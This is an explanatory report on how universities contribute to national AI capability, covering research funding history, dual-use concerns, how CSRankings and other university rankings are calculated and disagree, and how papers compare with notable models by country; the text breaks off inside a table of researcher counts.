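# Universities and national AI capability: rankings, talent pipelines and dual-use research

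## How universities contribute to a country's AI capability

A country's AI capability is its ability to build, run and apply advanced artificial intelligence. It depends on people, computing power, money and organisations. Universities mainly supply the people, along with much of the published research those people use. Some university laboratories also build AI models, and some graduates found companies that build them.

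The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a US think tank on technology and national security, describes AI as a stack of elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications, and their integration into a working system. Universities are strong in talent and algorithms and occasionally important for data. Companies and governments own most of the rest.

### The supply line

Universities use research funding to train students and produce papers, company founders and a few models. In the United States, the federal government long supplied the vast majority of university research money in computing, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of that support. The money paid for both new technology and training, since doctoral students learn to do research by working on a professor's funded problem. Companies and government agencies hire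 the graduates and use the papers to build systems that work outside a laboratory.

Speech recognition went from university research to a commercial product, with government funding along the way. In 1970 James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Rockefeller University, became interested in getting computers to follow natural speech. Rockefeller had no speech experts and no suitable computers, so they moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a large programme on the problem. Most researchers in the field tried to give the machine context, such as who was speaking, what that person knew and the rules of English. The Bakers instead used statistics, such as the probability that two or three words follow one another, and their program soon did better than its competitors. They took their doctorates in 1975, worked at IBM and then at an Exxon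 subsidiary, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. From 1986, DARPA contracts helped pay for the company's research. In July 1997 Dragon released a dictation program that could follow continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

It took more than a quarter of a century to get from student project to successful product. IBM and Exxon employed the Bakers along the way, and the disk-drive maker Seagate bought a quarter of their company to finance the last stage. A count of Carnegie Mellon's papers would include the start of this work but leave out most of its cost. The Bakers' route was common. The National Research Council observed that many founders of computer and internet companies got their first hands-on experience as graduate students on federally funded university research.

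### Models, weights and know-how

In comparisons of countries' AI capability, *compute* means the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months as more capable ones appear.

A *notable model* is one on a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Epoch AI selects models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, relies on this list but warns that it is selected by hand and is not a complete count. A small university model can be notable because many researchers cite it, even if it is far from the frontier. Most national comparisons of "leading models" still use the list because no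 better source covers as many years.

*Open weights* means that a developer releases a model's trained parameters, the numbers set during training, so that others can download and run it. The developer may still not explain how to reproduce the model. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI sorted by access to training code, 80 were released without it. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) complain that firms often publish weights but withhold training data and evaluation methods, so the models appear open but other scientists have little to check.

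Even a full set of files would leave out *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and pass on mainly by working alongside others. For example, an engineer may be able to tell early on that a training run is going wrong, and have a fair idea why, without ever having written that skill down. Papers circulate freely and files can be copied in minutes, but tacit knowledge moves mostly when people change jobs.

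### Civil and military uses

Dual-use research is research whose results serve both civil and military, or otherwise harmful, purposes. Speech recognition is again a simple example. The brokerage Charles Schwab used DARPA-funded technology to give customers share prices over the telephone. DARPA also provided devices for use in Bosnia that turned spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian. (US biosecurity policy has a narrower phrase, "dual use research of concern", which ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* confines to the life sciences. ASPR is the US health department's office for emergency preparedness.)

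Almost any technology is dual-use to some degree, but AI is unusually hard to classify, partly because inspectors cannot measure it as they can nuclear plants and missiles. Civilian power stations typically run on low-enriched uranium, while a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the enrichment level is a useful warning sign. For the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American experts developed equipment that told one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites that case to argue that trained experts can check such readings against an objective standard, whereas there is no comparable test for detecting in advance the harm an AI system may do.

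*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats nuclear technology as partly separable into civil and military uses by enrichment level, and AI research as completely inseparable. Both claims seem too simple. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, which is why inspectors have to go inside. And some AI work is plainly military, such as software that selects targets for a particular weapon.

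*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses a framework from political science that separates two properties of a technology: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology sits in a small number of isolated plants, so a government can let inspectors in without exposing much else. The uses of general-purpose AI are nearly impossible to tell apart, and it is likely to be integrated throughout the armed forces and economy. An inspection thorough enough to find a violation would therefore also expose many unrelated military and commercial secrets.

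Universities face the dual-use problem at its earliest stage, before a method has a particular use. A paper on recognising objects in photographs can help someone sort holiday pictures or drone footage. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), Patrick Gallagher of the University of Pittsburgh said that governments could control older technologies according to their purpose, because each tended to have only one. He said the old controls fit AI badly because it is a shared platform that people adapt to many purposes.

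### From defence money to company laboratories

American AI began with private funding, but defence money soon followed. The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of the early work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at what is now Carnegie Mellon. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a military-funded electronics laboratory gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky what McCarthy remembered as "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" in return for supervising some graduate students. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, recounts how these four men founded the three leading AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

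The scale of US support for AI research changed in 1962, when DARPA (then ARPA) set up an office for information processing. According to the National Research Council, the agency provided most of that support from the 1960s through the 1990s. In the early years, DARPA-funded Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, and researchers felt little obligation to produce applications. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the office, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" military utility. Funding for the three big laboratories hardly fell, but DARPA's managers began asking for interim reports and tangible results.

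Neural networks, the method behind today's AI, had a harder time. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. The US military paid for a famous early one in the late 1950s, but in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could do. By the 1980s the subject had vanished from AI textbooks. The field revived mostly outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, according to *Between the Booms*, another column in the same Communications of the ACM series. The groups that continued the work were led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Yann LeCun at New York University and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because he opposed computer scientists' involvement in "Star Wars", the Reagan administration's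 missile defence programme.

Canada gained from Hinton's move there and paid to keep that advantage. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes how the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and a federal research council supported Hinton from 1987, when most of the field was sceptical. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme under Hinton that brought Bengio, LeCun and others together. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, and the school has since produced more than 2,700 alumni. This is CIFAR's account of its own success, but the dates show that the support came long before there was anything to sell.

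Defence funding and company research both contributed to the development of neural networks. Pyati, in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, credits the Defense Department and two civilian agencies with sustaining the work that Hinton and two colleagues did on neural networks in the 1980s. Pyati writes for an association of US research universities, which has an interest in reminding the Pentagon of universities' past contributions. The first prominent success of the revived method came from a company, Bell Labs, where LeCun was on the staff and Bengio was a postdoctoral researcher. It built a system for reading handwritten digits that went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

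The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat all its rivals in an image-recognition competition. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) describes how two Toronto graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it with Hinton as their adviser. They trained it on one computer with two Nvidia graphics cards, using ImageNet, a set of images that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li had assembled. Universities had supplied the people, the method and the data, and the hardware was something a graduate student could get. Google later bought the company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton started.

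Industry has pulled ahead since then. Epoch AI credits companies with 87 of the notable models of 2025 and universities working alone with one. Chesterman and Loy, both at the National University of Singapore, point out that important research has often happened outside universities, such as at Bell Labs or in the Manhattan Project. They argue that AI is different because so much other research and economic activity will come to depend on it, while the talent, data and computing power are concentrating in a small number of firms.

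### What universities do not supply

Universities' clearest shortage is computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four is twice the number AlexNet needed, and modern GPUs are far faster, so academics have not lost computing power in absolute terms, but they have fallen behind the frontier. The compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, which is more than fivefold a year, and Stanford HAI estimates the world's total AI computing capacity as equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

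Buying chips takes capital. Chesterman and Loy report that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. Several governments have responded by providing shared public computing, including a pilot national AI research resource in the United States and the Isambard-AI facility in Britain. These resources help, but the benefits are uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

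Some people with long experience in security policy still put talent first. At the National Academies workshop, Susan Gordon, formerly the second-ranking official in US national intelligence, called talent the great supply-chain issue of the time, ahead of microchips. She was speaking about American science and technology as a whole, and may well be right about that. Her claim is harder to accept without qualification for frontier AI, because skilled people with only four GPUs each cannot train a frontier model.

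A country's standing in academic AI appears to be only a partial guide to its ability to build advanced systems. China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants, according to Stanford HAI, but the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. Canada, which supported neural network research for decades before the technology became successful, produced one. China still produced far more than any other country except the United States, so academic strength does seem to be associated with producing notable models.

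## What university AI rankings measure

Ngo (2026), in the news report *China’s Tsinghua University named world’s best for AI*, uses rankings from the website CSRankings to report that Tsinghua, in Beijing, leads the world in AI and that seven of the top ten institutions are Chinese. Other reports that month named different winners using the same site, and other rankings for 2026 put Tsinghua anywhere from third to eighteenth. The rankings disagree mainly because they count different things. They supply much of the evidence in arguments about which country leads in academic AI.

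### How CSRankings calculates a score

*Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings), maintained by the computer scientist Emery Berger, scores institutions by what their professors publish at selective conferences. Computer scientists tend to publish their main results at conferences rather than in journals, as most other scientists do. The CSRankings *Frequently asked questions* describes the method.

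The site divides computer science into areas and picks a few top conferences for each. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) counts 27 areas and 64 conferences, grouped into AI, systems, theory and interdisciplinary work. The AI group has five areas, one of which is also called "artificial intelligence". The others are computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, and the web and information retrieval (roughly, search). In machine learning, for example, only papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS count, and a paper must be at least six pages long. An area qualifies only if at least 50 R1 universities, the most research-intensive ones in the United States, have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. This test considers only American universities, although people now use the table to compare countries.

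Only professors bring credit to their universities. To be listed, a person needs a full-time, tenure-track post (the site defines full-time as at least a 75% appointment) and the right to supervise computer science doctorates alone. Professors from any department can be listed if they meet these conditions, so an electrical engineer may qualify. Students and company researchers add nothing to their institutions' scores, although a student who later becomes a professor brings credit for earlier papers to the new employer.

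Each paper is worth one point, split equally among its authors, so a listed professor earns the university 1/*k* for a paper with *k* authors, whatever jobs the other authors have. If a professor writes a paper with four students, the university gets 0.2 and the remaining 0.8 is not counted. A university's *adjusted count* in an area is the sum of these shares.

To combine areas, the site adds one to each adjusted count and takes the geometric mean:

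score = [(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (cₙ + 1)]^(1/n)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the adjusted counts in the n areas the reader has selected. The formula adds one to each count, multiplies the results and takes the nth root. Because this is a geometric mean, one weak area lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. The added one keeps a department with no papers in one area from scoring zero overall. A department with no papers in any of the areas scores 1.

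Suppose department A has adjusted counts of 60 in machine learning and 4 in theory (treated as a single area), while department B has 20 in each.

| | Machine learning | Theory | Score on machine learning alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 60 | 4 | 61 | √(61 × 5) ≈ 17.5 |
| Department B | 20 | 20 | 21 | √(21 × 21) = 21 |

A scores much higher than B in machine learning, but B has the higher combined score, even though A has 64 points in total and B has 40. To match B's combined score, A would need about 27 more points in machine learning or just over two more in theory.

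The same thing happens inside the AI ranking, because it combines five areas. A department with 30 points in each of four areas and none in the fifth, the web and information retrieval, has 120 points in total and scores 15.6, while a department with 15 points in all five has only 75 points but scores 16. Research on web search therefore counts as much toward a university's AI rank as research on machine learning, which is a strange weighting for anyone who wants to know who can build advanced models.

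### Three winners from one website

CSRankings has no fixed annual edition. A visitor selects a region, a set of research areas and a range of years, and the site calculates the ranking. By default it shows only American universities, so any worldwide ranking depends on the settings someone chose. News reports of "the 2026 CSRankings" often omit some of these settings.

Ngo's report covers AI worldwide but gives no range of years. A Vietnamese report, Znews' *Trường đại học Trung Quốc 'thống trị' về một ngành học*, specifies that it used the site's December 2025 data for all five AI areas and papers from 2025 and 2026. Peking University came first with 13.6 and Tsinghua second with 12.6. Khánh Linh's *Các đại học châu Á thống trị bảng xếp hạng AI* lists the mid-January scores for the same five areas. No score had changed by more than 0.2 and the order was the same, so the scores almost certainly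 cover the same years. Peking's January score was 13.4, which is what a department would get with 12.4 points in every area.

Nanjing University came first in a third version with 23.7 points, according to 鄭's report on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *南京大學人工智能學科登2026CSRankings第一 中國高校包攬前十*. Peking came seventh, and Tsinghua was outside the top ten. This list most likely covers only the area called "artificial intelligence", which consists of two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI.

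| Report | Areas | Years | First | Tsinghua | Carnegie Mellon | Chinese institutions in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | AI | Not given | Tsinghua | 1st | 3rd | 7 |
| Khánh Linh | Five AI areas | Probably 2025–2026 | Peking | 2nd | 14th | 8 |
| 鄭 | Probably one area | Not given | Nanjing | Below 10th | 12th | 10 |

The range of years probably explains most of the gap between the first two rows. A longer period favors universities that have been strong for a long time over those that have grown quickly. In CSRankings' scores for all of computer science in 2019–2023, which Luo reproduces, Carnegie Mellon was first and Tsinghua third.

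Universities advertise the version of a ranking that puts them first. *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings* (Wu, 2026), an article on Peking University's website, announces that the university ranks first in AI and that Chinese institutions hold all of the top eight places, but Khánh Linh's list from the same month has the National University of Singapore eighth. Which university ranks first is therefore weak evidence of anything. The number of Chinese institutions in the top ten is much stronger evidence, since it is at least seven in every version.

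### Large departments have an advantage

CSRankings does not correct for the size of a department, since nothing in its formula divides by the number of professors. Some accounts wrongly say that it does. AcademicJobs' *Tsinghua University Tops Global AI Rankings*, for example, describes the site as "normalizing for faculty size". The mistake may come from a line in the site's explanation about normalising for "sizes of areas", which refers to fields of research.

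A university's size makes a large difference to its rank. Khánh Linh's list includes the number of professors who published in the chosen areas. The University of Science and Technology of China scored 11.6 with 44 such professors, while Nanjing scored 10.0 with 96. Dividing each score by the number of professors is a crude test, because it ignores those who published nothing, but it reorders the top twenty substantially. The University of Science and Technology of China moves from fifth to first, the National University of Singapore from eighth to second, Peking from first to the lower middle, and Nanjing from sixth to last.

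The correction does not help Carnegie Mellon, because its 7.1 came from 55 professors. Being smaller than its Chinese rivals therefore does not fully explain its low place in the recent list.

Whether a ranking should correct for department size depends on what it is used for. A student choosing where to do a doctorate may prefer a small department where most professors are productive. But a country gets more research from 96 active professors than from 44 of similar quality, so the uncorrected total is arguably the better measure for national comparisons. A reader of the blog Cryptography Engineering argued that averages would also penalise departments for hiring young professors who have not yet published much.

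### How much work goes into a paper

In 2024 the three top machine learning conferences published 9,364 papers, compared with 191 at the three top conferences in algorithms and complexity. Luo tried to estimate how much work a paper takes in each field, using a unit called an "ICLR point", which is the work that goes into an average machine learning paper.

Luo could not measure effort directly and used the number of professors as a substitute. The data covered 30,402 professors at 646 universities and all papers at the listed conferences from 2019 to 2023. If a professor published in two areas, Luo assigned half a person to each. Dividing the professors in an area by its papers gives the average effort per paper. Machine learning had the equivalent of about 1,717 professors and 22,851 papers, or 13 papers per professor over five years. Algorithms had 483 professors and 2,121 papers, or a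 little over four per professor. On this measure, an algorithms paper takes about three times as much work as a machine learning paper. Compared with a machine learning paper, a computer vision paper takes slightly less work, at 0.83 points, and a programming languages paper takes five times as much.

These estimates are rough because they assume that professors in every field put in the same effort and direct most of it at the listed conferences. Computational biology researchers publish mostly in journals, so that field's figure of 5.34 points is not credible. Luo also warns that the number of grants and graduate students affects the result. In addition, Luo counted every paper at the conferences but measured effort only by the number of professors. This matters for AI in particular because company laboratories write many machine learning papers without any professor, which makes the field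 look more productive per professor than it is.

The geometric mean already accounts for part of the difference between fields. If every department published twice as much machine learning, their order on a combined ranking would hardly change. The method weighs large and small areas only approximately the same, because it adds one to a department's points in each area before taking the mean, though an earlier version of CSRankings' *Frequently asked questions* claimed the weighting was equal. Doubling from 20 to 40 points in machine learning multiplies a department's figure for that area by 1.95 (from 21 to 41), while doubling from 1 to 2 in algorithms multiplies it by only 1.5 (from 2 to 3). Small fields therefore count for somewhat less, particularly over a short range of years, when most departments have only a point or two in them.

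Luo also ranked universities by adding up their ICLR points instead of taking a geometric mean. For 2019–2023, Carnegie Mellon stayed first and Tsinghua moved up from third to second. Zhejiang University, which publishes heavily in AI, rose from 17th to 9th, while Northeastern University in Boston, whose output is spread across many fields, dropped from 19th to 25th. Neither order is the correct one, because CSRankings rewards breadth across computer science and a simple sum favours departments that concentrate on a few fields. A government that wants to know which universities have AI expertise has good reason to look at the sum, or at the AI areas alone.

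### Which conferences count

CSRankings limits each area to conferences of similar selectivity, size and influence, so that professors have no reason to aim for an easier one. In programming languages, it chose two conferences that each accept about a fifth of submissions. Such cut-offs always leave out some good work. COLT, a conference on the theory of machine learning, is not on the list. Matthew Green, the cryptographer behind Cryptography Engineering, complained early on that NDSS, a respected security conference, did not count because the site allowed only three conferences per field. The site now offers NDSS as an optional extra.

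Papers in *Nature* and *Science* do not count either, because the site takes its data from DBLP, a computer science bibliography that does not index general science journals. A *Nature* paper that uses AI to solve a problem in biology adds nothing to the university's score, even though a government may want to encourage such work.

### Why Berger avoided surveys and citations

Berger's main target was the ranking of American doctoral programmes by the magazine US News, which surveys department heads and directors of graduate studies. Such a survey measures reputation, and nobody outside can check why respondents answered as they did. CSRankings publishes all its code and data. Berger admits the method is "bean-counting", but intends it to "count the right beans", because professors already want to publish at the conferences it counts and doing so is hard.

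CSRankings does not count citations, although they could give important papers more weight than minor ones. Berger objects that people manipulate them. Some universities tell their staff to cite one another, and groups of researchers trade citations in what critics call cartels. Complete citation data also cost money, and Google Scholar, the best-known free source, often confuses authors with similar names. Berger argues that publication at a selective conference already serves as a proxy for citations, since papers there attract far more of them on average. But the project's description on GitHub lists adding citations "in some form" as a long-term goal.

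The argument from averages is the weak part of this defence. Only one of the AlexNet paper's three authors, Hinton, was a professor, so the paper could earn the University of Toronto at most a third of a point, the same as a rarely cited three-author paper at the same conference. That is a serious fault in a measure of influence on AI. Counting each country's most-cited papers, as some national comparisons do, avoids this fault but has the problems Berger describes.

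Temple University's *Scholar Ranking* uses citations to rank departments. It starts from the number of citations of each professor's tenth most-cited paper, so a professor gains little from a single famous paper or a long list of minor ones. *Scholar Ranking 2023* (2023) found that this ranking agreed with the US News survey more closely than CSRankings did, although below about 90th place CSRankings agreed better. The closer overall agreement may mean that department heads are good at recognising influential research, or that a department's fame attracts both citations and high marks in the survey.

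University rankings made by different methods can be similar overall. *Venue Analytics* (2019) built rankings from publication records and found that they correlated highly with established ones. Even when rankings of hundreds of universities correlate highly, the top twenty places, which newspapers report, can differ greatly.

### What the count encourages

Green accepted that CSRankings was better than the US News survey but worried about its effect on behaviour. It splits the credit for a paper equally among its authors, so a professor who writes a paper with one student earns half a point. Adding a second student cuts that to a third, even if the second student improves the paper and learns something from it. Green also expected the rule to favour theoretical papers, which usually have fewer authors, over systems papers in fields that contain both. In Luo's figures for 57 recent candidates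 for jobs at leading departments, dividing total points by author-adjusted points gives roughly 4.4 authors per paper in theory and 5.4 in systems, which suggests a modest effect.

The maintainers of CSRankings respond that without the split, anyone could inflate a score by adding names. They also considered dividing the point among listed professors only, but found that this would create worse incentives. Senior professors would gain when a junior co-author failed to get tenure and left the list, and a co-author's death would raise everyone else's credit. These objections are fair, and any simple rule seems to require some penalty for large teams.

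The objection about pressure to publish more papers is harder to answer. Bowman, who works on programming languages, argues in *The Structure and Interpretation of Computer Science Academic Metrics* that polishing a paper takes time a researcher could spend on the next one, so researchers who put quality first lose out when departments reward the number of papers. Bowman also says that committees have used CSRankings to judge the quality of publications and that researchers have picked conferences to improve their score, but gives no figures to show how common this is.

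Output at the top is very high. In the article announcing Peking's first place, Wu reports that thirteen of its professors each published more than ten papers at leading conferences, and that one published 19. A professor with a large group of able students can put their name to many good papers. But CSRankings gives the same credit for 19 routine papers as for 19 excellent ones with the same number of authors, so a government cannot use the ranking to tell which it is getting.

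### What the other rankings count

Most of the better-known rankings cover whole universities, and Tsinghua's place on them depends on much more than AI.

The Nature Index counts articles from a selected list of 177 journals and one conference, according to Springer Nature's *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026). Its main measure, Share, divides each article among institutions according to how many of its authors work there. Students count as authors, unlike on CSRankings, so adding a student from the same university never reduces that university's share. The index covers very few of the places where AI researchers publish. The draft list of applied-science publications in Nature Research Intelligence's *Nature Index looks to expand into applied sciences* (2025) had one conference, on robotics, and none on machine learning. Shi's *China’s Zhejiang University tops Harvard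 in Nature Index world academic rankings* reports that Chinese universities took nine of the top ten academic places in 2026, with Tsinghua third. This is impressive evidence about Chinese science in general, but it mostly reflects fields such as chemistry and physics.

Times Higher Education, a British publication, relies much more on opinion. Surveys of academics make up 33% of the score in its *World University Rankings 2027* (2026), with 15% for teaching reputation and 18% for research reputation. Citations and related measures make up another 30%. The rest includes income, patents, the ratio of staff to students and the share of staff and students from abroad.

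Times Higher Education's *Best universities in China 2026* places Tsinghua 12th in the world, with an overall score of 93. Tsinghua scored above 93 in every category except international outlook, where it got 53.4. That category carries only 7.5% of the weight but accounts for half of the seven points Tsinghua lost. A shortage of foreign students and co-authors may matter for other reasons, but it is poor evidence that a university's AI research is weak.

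Even the subject table for computer science differs sharply from CSRankings. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings by Subject 2026* (2026) ranks Oxford first, Cambridge second and ETH Zurich third. Carnegie Mellon is seventh, and Peking, in tenth place, is the first Chinese university to reach the top ten. The subject tables use the same kinds of indicator as the main one, with different weights, so reputation and income still affect the results.

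ShanghaiRanking, a Chinese consultancy, publishes a general table and subject tables. Its general table, the *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)*, uses six indicators, including the Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals (the best-known prizes in mathematics) won by a university's staff and former students. These prizes often honour work from decades ago, which helps old universities. Tsinghua was 18th in the 2026 edition (ShanghaiRanking, 2026).

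ShanghaiRanking added a separate AI table in 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai universities secure four first places in Global Ranking of Academic Subjects* (2025) reports that Tsinghua ranked second in that table and Zhejiang fourth. ShanghaiRanking (2025) describes nine possible indicators for its subject tables, including prizes, highly cited researchers, journal editors, citations and papers at top venues. For computer science and AI, the top venues are 26 conferences that researchers nominated in a survey. To score each indicator, ShanghaiRanking takes a university's result as a percentage of the best university's and then takes the square root. A university with a quarter of the leader's papers therefore gets half the marks for that indicator, so volume counts for less than in a straight tally.

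US News publishes a global ranking as well as the American survey that Berger criticised. According to CityU Library's *A Brief Understanding of U.S. News & World Report Best Global Universities* (2025), reputation makes up a quarter of the global ranking, and publications, citations and international collaboration make up most of the rest. U.S. News & World Report's *U.S. News Unveils 2026-2027 Best Global Universities Rankings* (2026) places Tsinghua sixth. The US News ranking for AI leaves out the reputation survey. For the 2024–2025 edition, in which Tsinghua came first, IREG Observatory's *Best universities for artificial intelligence* lists only measures of publications, citations and collaboration.

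| Ranking | Subject | What it mainly counts | Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRankings (Ngo) | AI | Professors' papers at top conferences | 1st |
| CSRankings, recent papers (Khánh Linh) | AI | The same | 2nd |
| Nature Index 2026 (Shi) | Natural, health, applied and social sciences | Articles in selected journals | 3rd |
| U.S. News & World Report, 2026–2027 | All | Publications, citations, reputation | 6th |
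| Times Higher Education, 2026 | All | Reputation, citations, teaching, income | 12th |
| ShanghaiRanking, 2026 | All | Prizes, highly cited researchers, publications | 18th |
| Times Higher Education, 2026 | Computer science | Reputation, citations, teaching, income | Below 10th |

Some of this spread comes from comparing AI tables with tables for whole universities. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore allows a fairer test because it appears in four AI tables. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore’s NTU ranks No. 1 in AI globally; NUS leads in engineering* reports that in 2026 Nanyang ranked first with ShanghaiRanking, second with US News and fourth with QS, a British rankings company. On CSRankings it was eighth in Ngo's report and twelfth in Khánh Linh's. Few people would doubt that Nanyang is among the world's strongest universities for AI research, but the tables are not a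 good reason to call it better or worse than its close rivals.

### Researchers outside universities

University rankings leave out most of the work that companies do. According to CSRankings, companies do not generally publish lists of their staff, so it could not reliably include them. A paper written only by company researchers earns no credit. When a professor writes a paper with nine company researchers, the university gets a tenth of a point and nobody is credited with the rest. A professor who spends half the week at a company laboratory falls below the 75% threshold for inclusion and should not be listed.

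Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models. If a professor leaves a university for a company laboratory in the same city, the university's score goes down, but the country still has the researcher, who will probably have far more computing power there.

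## Do leading papers lead to leading models?

Universities write most AI papers, but companies build most of the leading models. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4% and companies 11.5%. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from companies, five from companies and universities working together, and one from a university alone. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* points out that Epoch AI found no academic model for 2024.

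A few universities still help develop notable models. Tsinghua contributed to four in 2025, as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the University of Illinois contributed to three. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua each contributed to 26 and Carnegie Mellon to 25, compared with 25 for Alibaba and 191 for Google.

### Papers, patents and models by country

Countries show a similar split. China leads in papers, total citations and patents, while the United States leads in notable models and still has more of the 100 most-cited papers.

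| Stanford HAI's figures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The model counts in the table come from the PDF of Stanford HAI's report, which uses Epoch AI's list as of 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web version of the same chapter, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models and does not explain the difference. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, including old ones, so the two versions may use copies from different dates. The ratio of American to Chinese models is almost the same in both.

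Comparing one year's edition with the next is riskier, because Epoch AI must have added many older models between the 2025 and 2026 editions. *Move over Harvard and MIT* (Fore, 2025) reported that the 2025 edition credited the United States with 40 models and China with 15. Chinese output therefore seems to have doubled in a year, even though the 2026 edition reports that releases fell in all the major regions.

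The count also gives all notable models equal weight. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model may matter more. It had narrowed to 2.7% on a leaderboard of AI models by March 2026, according to a Stanford HAI figure cited by BCG, a consultancy.

China leads in the research figures, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the publications of 2024 but kept them in the total. Leaving them out would raise China's share to about 29% and the American share to 12%. The data also cover only publications in English. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* describes another report that puts China's share of citations in 2024 above 40%, twice Stanford HAI's figure.

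Patents are the weakest guide to who builds models. American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents 30%, which suggests that the average American patent has more influence. Part of the gap is due to age, since the United States had a much larger share of patents ten years ago and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports that IBM and Microsoft rank first and second among American holders in virtually every branch of AI. But IBM is not among the 20 organisations with the most notable models, either for 2025 alone or for the whole period since 2014.

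### Who is first in most-cited papers

Counting only the most-cited papers measures influence better than counting all papers. Each year Stanford HAI identifies the 100 most-cited AI publications and tallies them by the countries where their authors work.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

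A paper with authors in three countries counts once for each, so the national figures for 2024 add up to far more than 100. Hong Kong has a separate entry, with 15 papers in 2024. Adding these to China's 41 would give between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers have authors in both places, and could put China first. The list can also change after publication, because papers keep gaining citations.

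Tsinghua's reputation rests partly on a claim about this kind of list. Fore reports that Tsinghua has produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than any other school, but gives no years or counting rule. The claim seems to come from a Bloomberg story. Slashdot's *Chinese University Collected More AI Patents Than MIT, Stanford, Princeton and Harvard* summarises that story and adds the words "at last count". Both appeared in November 2025, before Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, in which Stanford and Google led with seven papers each. Tsinghua was not first in 2024, though it may well have been first among universities in an earlier year or over several years combined. The word "school" also excludes Google, which would be a rival in any list of organisations.

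Claims about patents need the same care. Fore says that Tsinghua's researchers *filed* 4,986 AI patents from 2005 to 2024, while the Slashdot summary says that the university *received* more than 900 in 2024. Patent offices reject many applications, so the number filed is not the number granted.

Companies are taking over model-building, but they produced only six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. They now publish less about their best work, so a list of influential papers is becoming a worse guide to who can build the best systems.

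### Small countries with many researchers

Smaller countries are a better test of whether research leads to models, because the United States and China are so large that they come near the top of almost any list. Stanford HAI takes its figures for researchers from Zeki, a data company that identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. Zeki's data exclude China.

| | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Papers in the 2024 top 100 | Notable models, 2025 |
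|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 46 | 50 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | 8 | 0 |
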